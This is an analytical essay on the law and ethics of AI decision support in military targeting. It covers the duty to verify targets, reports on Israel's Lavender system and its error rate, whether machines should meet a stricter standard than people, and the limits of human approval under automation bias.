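The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It isn't legally binding. Governments that endorse it say they will give military AI well-defined uses, test it throughout its life and keep the ability to switch it off. They also promise to train the people who use it, or approve its use, to guard against automation bias. The first version called for human control over actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 version left this out.

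On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't cover advice, so it would allow a program to sort satellite warnings or draft the options for the president's emergency call. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 had gone further by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. Petrov's work was to inform a launch decision, so a rule about launch authority alone would allow a government to automate it.

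Talks on a wider agreement have moved away from required checks. In early September 2026, American and Russian diplomats in Geneva removed from a draft text a requirement that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike, according to Fakti's summary of a Washington Post report. They also removed a requirement that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". In November the conference agreed to develop rules and gave experts two years to write them, but left open whether the rules would be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

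### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict limits how much weight a commander may give to a single adviser. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they doubt whether a building such as a school is in military use, they must presume it isn't. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts that it must take feasible precautions. Since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

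Courts judge a commander's decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, not by the outcome. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, over his devastation of northern Norway during a retreat. He had believed Soviet troops were close behind him. They weren't, but the tribunal accepted that the situation as it appeared to him could have justified the order.

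This test sets no percentage, but a tool's record is part of the information available to the commander. A commander who knows that one label in ten is wrong has more reason to check than one who has heard only that the tool is accurate. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that the user of a decision support system must have some means of assessing its limits in the particular setting. On that view, a force could not protect its commanders by never measuring the error rate. Relying solely on one system's output to decide that a target is lawful is also, in its view, unlikely to satisfy the law.

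The ICRC also insists that only people can make these legal judgements, and that they and their superiors remain responsible for them whatever software they used. It recommends checking a system's output against another source and leaving enough time to deliberate. How much time is feasible depends on the target. A missile in flight may leave only seconds, but a planner with three days can hardly argue that it was impossible to check a public map.

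### Lavender and the accepted ten percent

The best-known report of a force accepting an error rate by rule concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. By their account, the army allowed its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 percent were linked to armed groups. They said an officer typically spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating repeats the magazine's description of the staff as a "rubber stamp".

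At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. A tenth of those names is 3,700 people. The check could catch a woman whose phone had once belonged to a militant, but not the other kinds of mistake the officers described, such as a policeman whose contacts resembled a militant's or a man who shared a militant's name.

Like the 18 percent for Patriot, the 10 percent isn't a false-alarm rate. It would probably rise if staff lowered the score needed to get on the list to get more names, and the officers said the army did move this cut-off. By the threshold formula, striking a target who is 90 percent likely to be a militant makes sense only if killing the wrong person is less than nine times as bad as leaving a militant alive. This comparison doesn't count relatives or neighbours who might die in the same strike.

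The army denied the account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Later reporting conflicts with parts of both versions. People familiar with the system told The Washington Post in late 2024 that Lavender did predict how likely a person was to be a militant. They also said that staff needed human intelligence to support a prediction, although the army had cut the requirement from two pieces to one at the start of the war.

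Even one piece of evidence from a separate source would be a much better check than confirming that the target was a man. Evidence from the same phone records as the prediction would add almost nothing. All the figures come from unnamed people, and it is unclear whether the 20-second checks were normal practice or the habit of some units in the first weeks. If they were normal, they would be hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible, because the magazine's sources said that many targets were men at home, where there was often time to look longer.

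### One standard or two

A ten percent error rate sounds unacceptable to many people, but nobody has published the rate for analysts who chose the same kind of target without Lavender. People disagree about whether the analysts' rate should be the standard.

Some people want to hold human and machine advice to the same standard, because a family bombed by mistake suffers the same harm whether a person or a program made the error. Suppose that staff officers wrongly identify 10 percent of targets and a program wrongly identifies 5 percent. Over 200 targets, the officers would make 20 mistakes and the program 10. On this view, a force should use the program now, because waiting for its error rate to fall to 2 percent would mean 10 extra mistakes for every 200 targets in the meantime.

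Those who want a stricter standard for machines reply that the program is also faster. Even with half the officers' error rate, it will lead to 50 wrong strikes instead of 20 if it lets the staff strike 1,000 targets instead of 200. The other side can answer that the commander chooses the number of strikes, and that leaving 800 military targets alone may lengthen the war. That is fair, but forces buy such programs largely for their speed, so error rates alone don't show how many wrong targets will be hit.

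Machine errors also repeat. A hundred Patriot crews who each misjudge 1 percent of friendly jets will make scattered mistakes. If they all rely on software that is wrong about one particular descent, every jet that flies it is in danger on the same day, and an enemy who discovers the pattern can exploit it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, add that forces using the same models may all miss the same surprise. However, a shared fault is easier to repair, because engineers can tighten one set of criteria for every battery overnight, whereas retraining a hundred crews takes months. Somebody must still notice the fault early, which is harder when one wrong answer looks like agreement among many crews.

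Accountability is the other reason for a stricter standard for machines, since a court can try an officer but not a program. Human Rights Watch (2023) called Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to this and other concerns. Supporters of one standard for both answer that the law already holds people responsible for the tools they use, and that people's own mistakes often go unpunished too. Nobody from the Vincennes, for example, faced a court martial. The ICRC agrees that responsibility stays with people, but warns that decision support systems may make it harder to enforce individual criminal responsibility. NSPM-11 makes commanders personally accountable for some uses of AI. Small Wars Journal's summary lists these as censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, and does not mention hitting the wrong target.

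The arguments about scale and repetition are strong, but they justify asking for more evidence about a machine more than asking for a lower error rate. A program that is right more often than the available people is the better adviser on that task. However, a force still needs to know how the program's errors cluster, how many more decisions it will lead to, and whether the current version is the one that passed the test. People need less testing of this kind because their errors are less uniform, though they would benefit from more than they get. CSET recommends that units appoint an officer to record both the system's flaws and its users' mistakes, as safety officers already do for accidents. These records would let a commander compare people and machines on real work.

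### What an approval is worth at speed

Critics doubt that having a person check the machine does much, though both sides usually assume that someone will. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to the ICRC, the check weakens when one system merges steps that separate people used to carry out, because the last person is left to decide only whether to trust the system. Keating quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, as saying that bad officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

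Brittain-Hale and Soldaat write that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when these are demonstrably wrong. That figure, which they take from other research, is far higher than in the aircraft experiment, where cadets followed wrong advice in about 8 percent of rounds and young civilians in 18 percent. Participants in that experiment had already given their own answers, which probably explains part of the difference.

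The value of an approval depends on where in this range the approvers fall. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. Approvers who accept 70 percent of wrong recommendations stop 15 of the 50, while approvers as careful as the cadets stop about 46. Defenders of approval can fairly say that stopping even 15 is worthwhile. An approval rule also prevents an attack when the radio link fails or nobody is at the desk, and it ensures that someone has to explain the decision. Its critics' best answer is that a weak check can be worse than none if it reassures everyone else, as the repeated reviews at Minab may have done. A government may also cite the approval when it should cite the error rate.

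A commander can set the time available for each approval. The cell of 20 people in the Minab example could give each of 1,000 targets nearly ten minutes in an eight-hour day. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book that puts Project Maven's pace at up to 5,000 targets a day, which would leave the same cell less than two minutes for each. A rule could set a minimum time for each check, say ten minutes for a building, so that the number of qualified people limits the number of strikes. That would slow a campaign, and commanders would want an exception for targets about to escape. But the rule would be more exact than a requirement for "a human in the loop", because an inspector could check afterwards how long each approval took.
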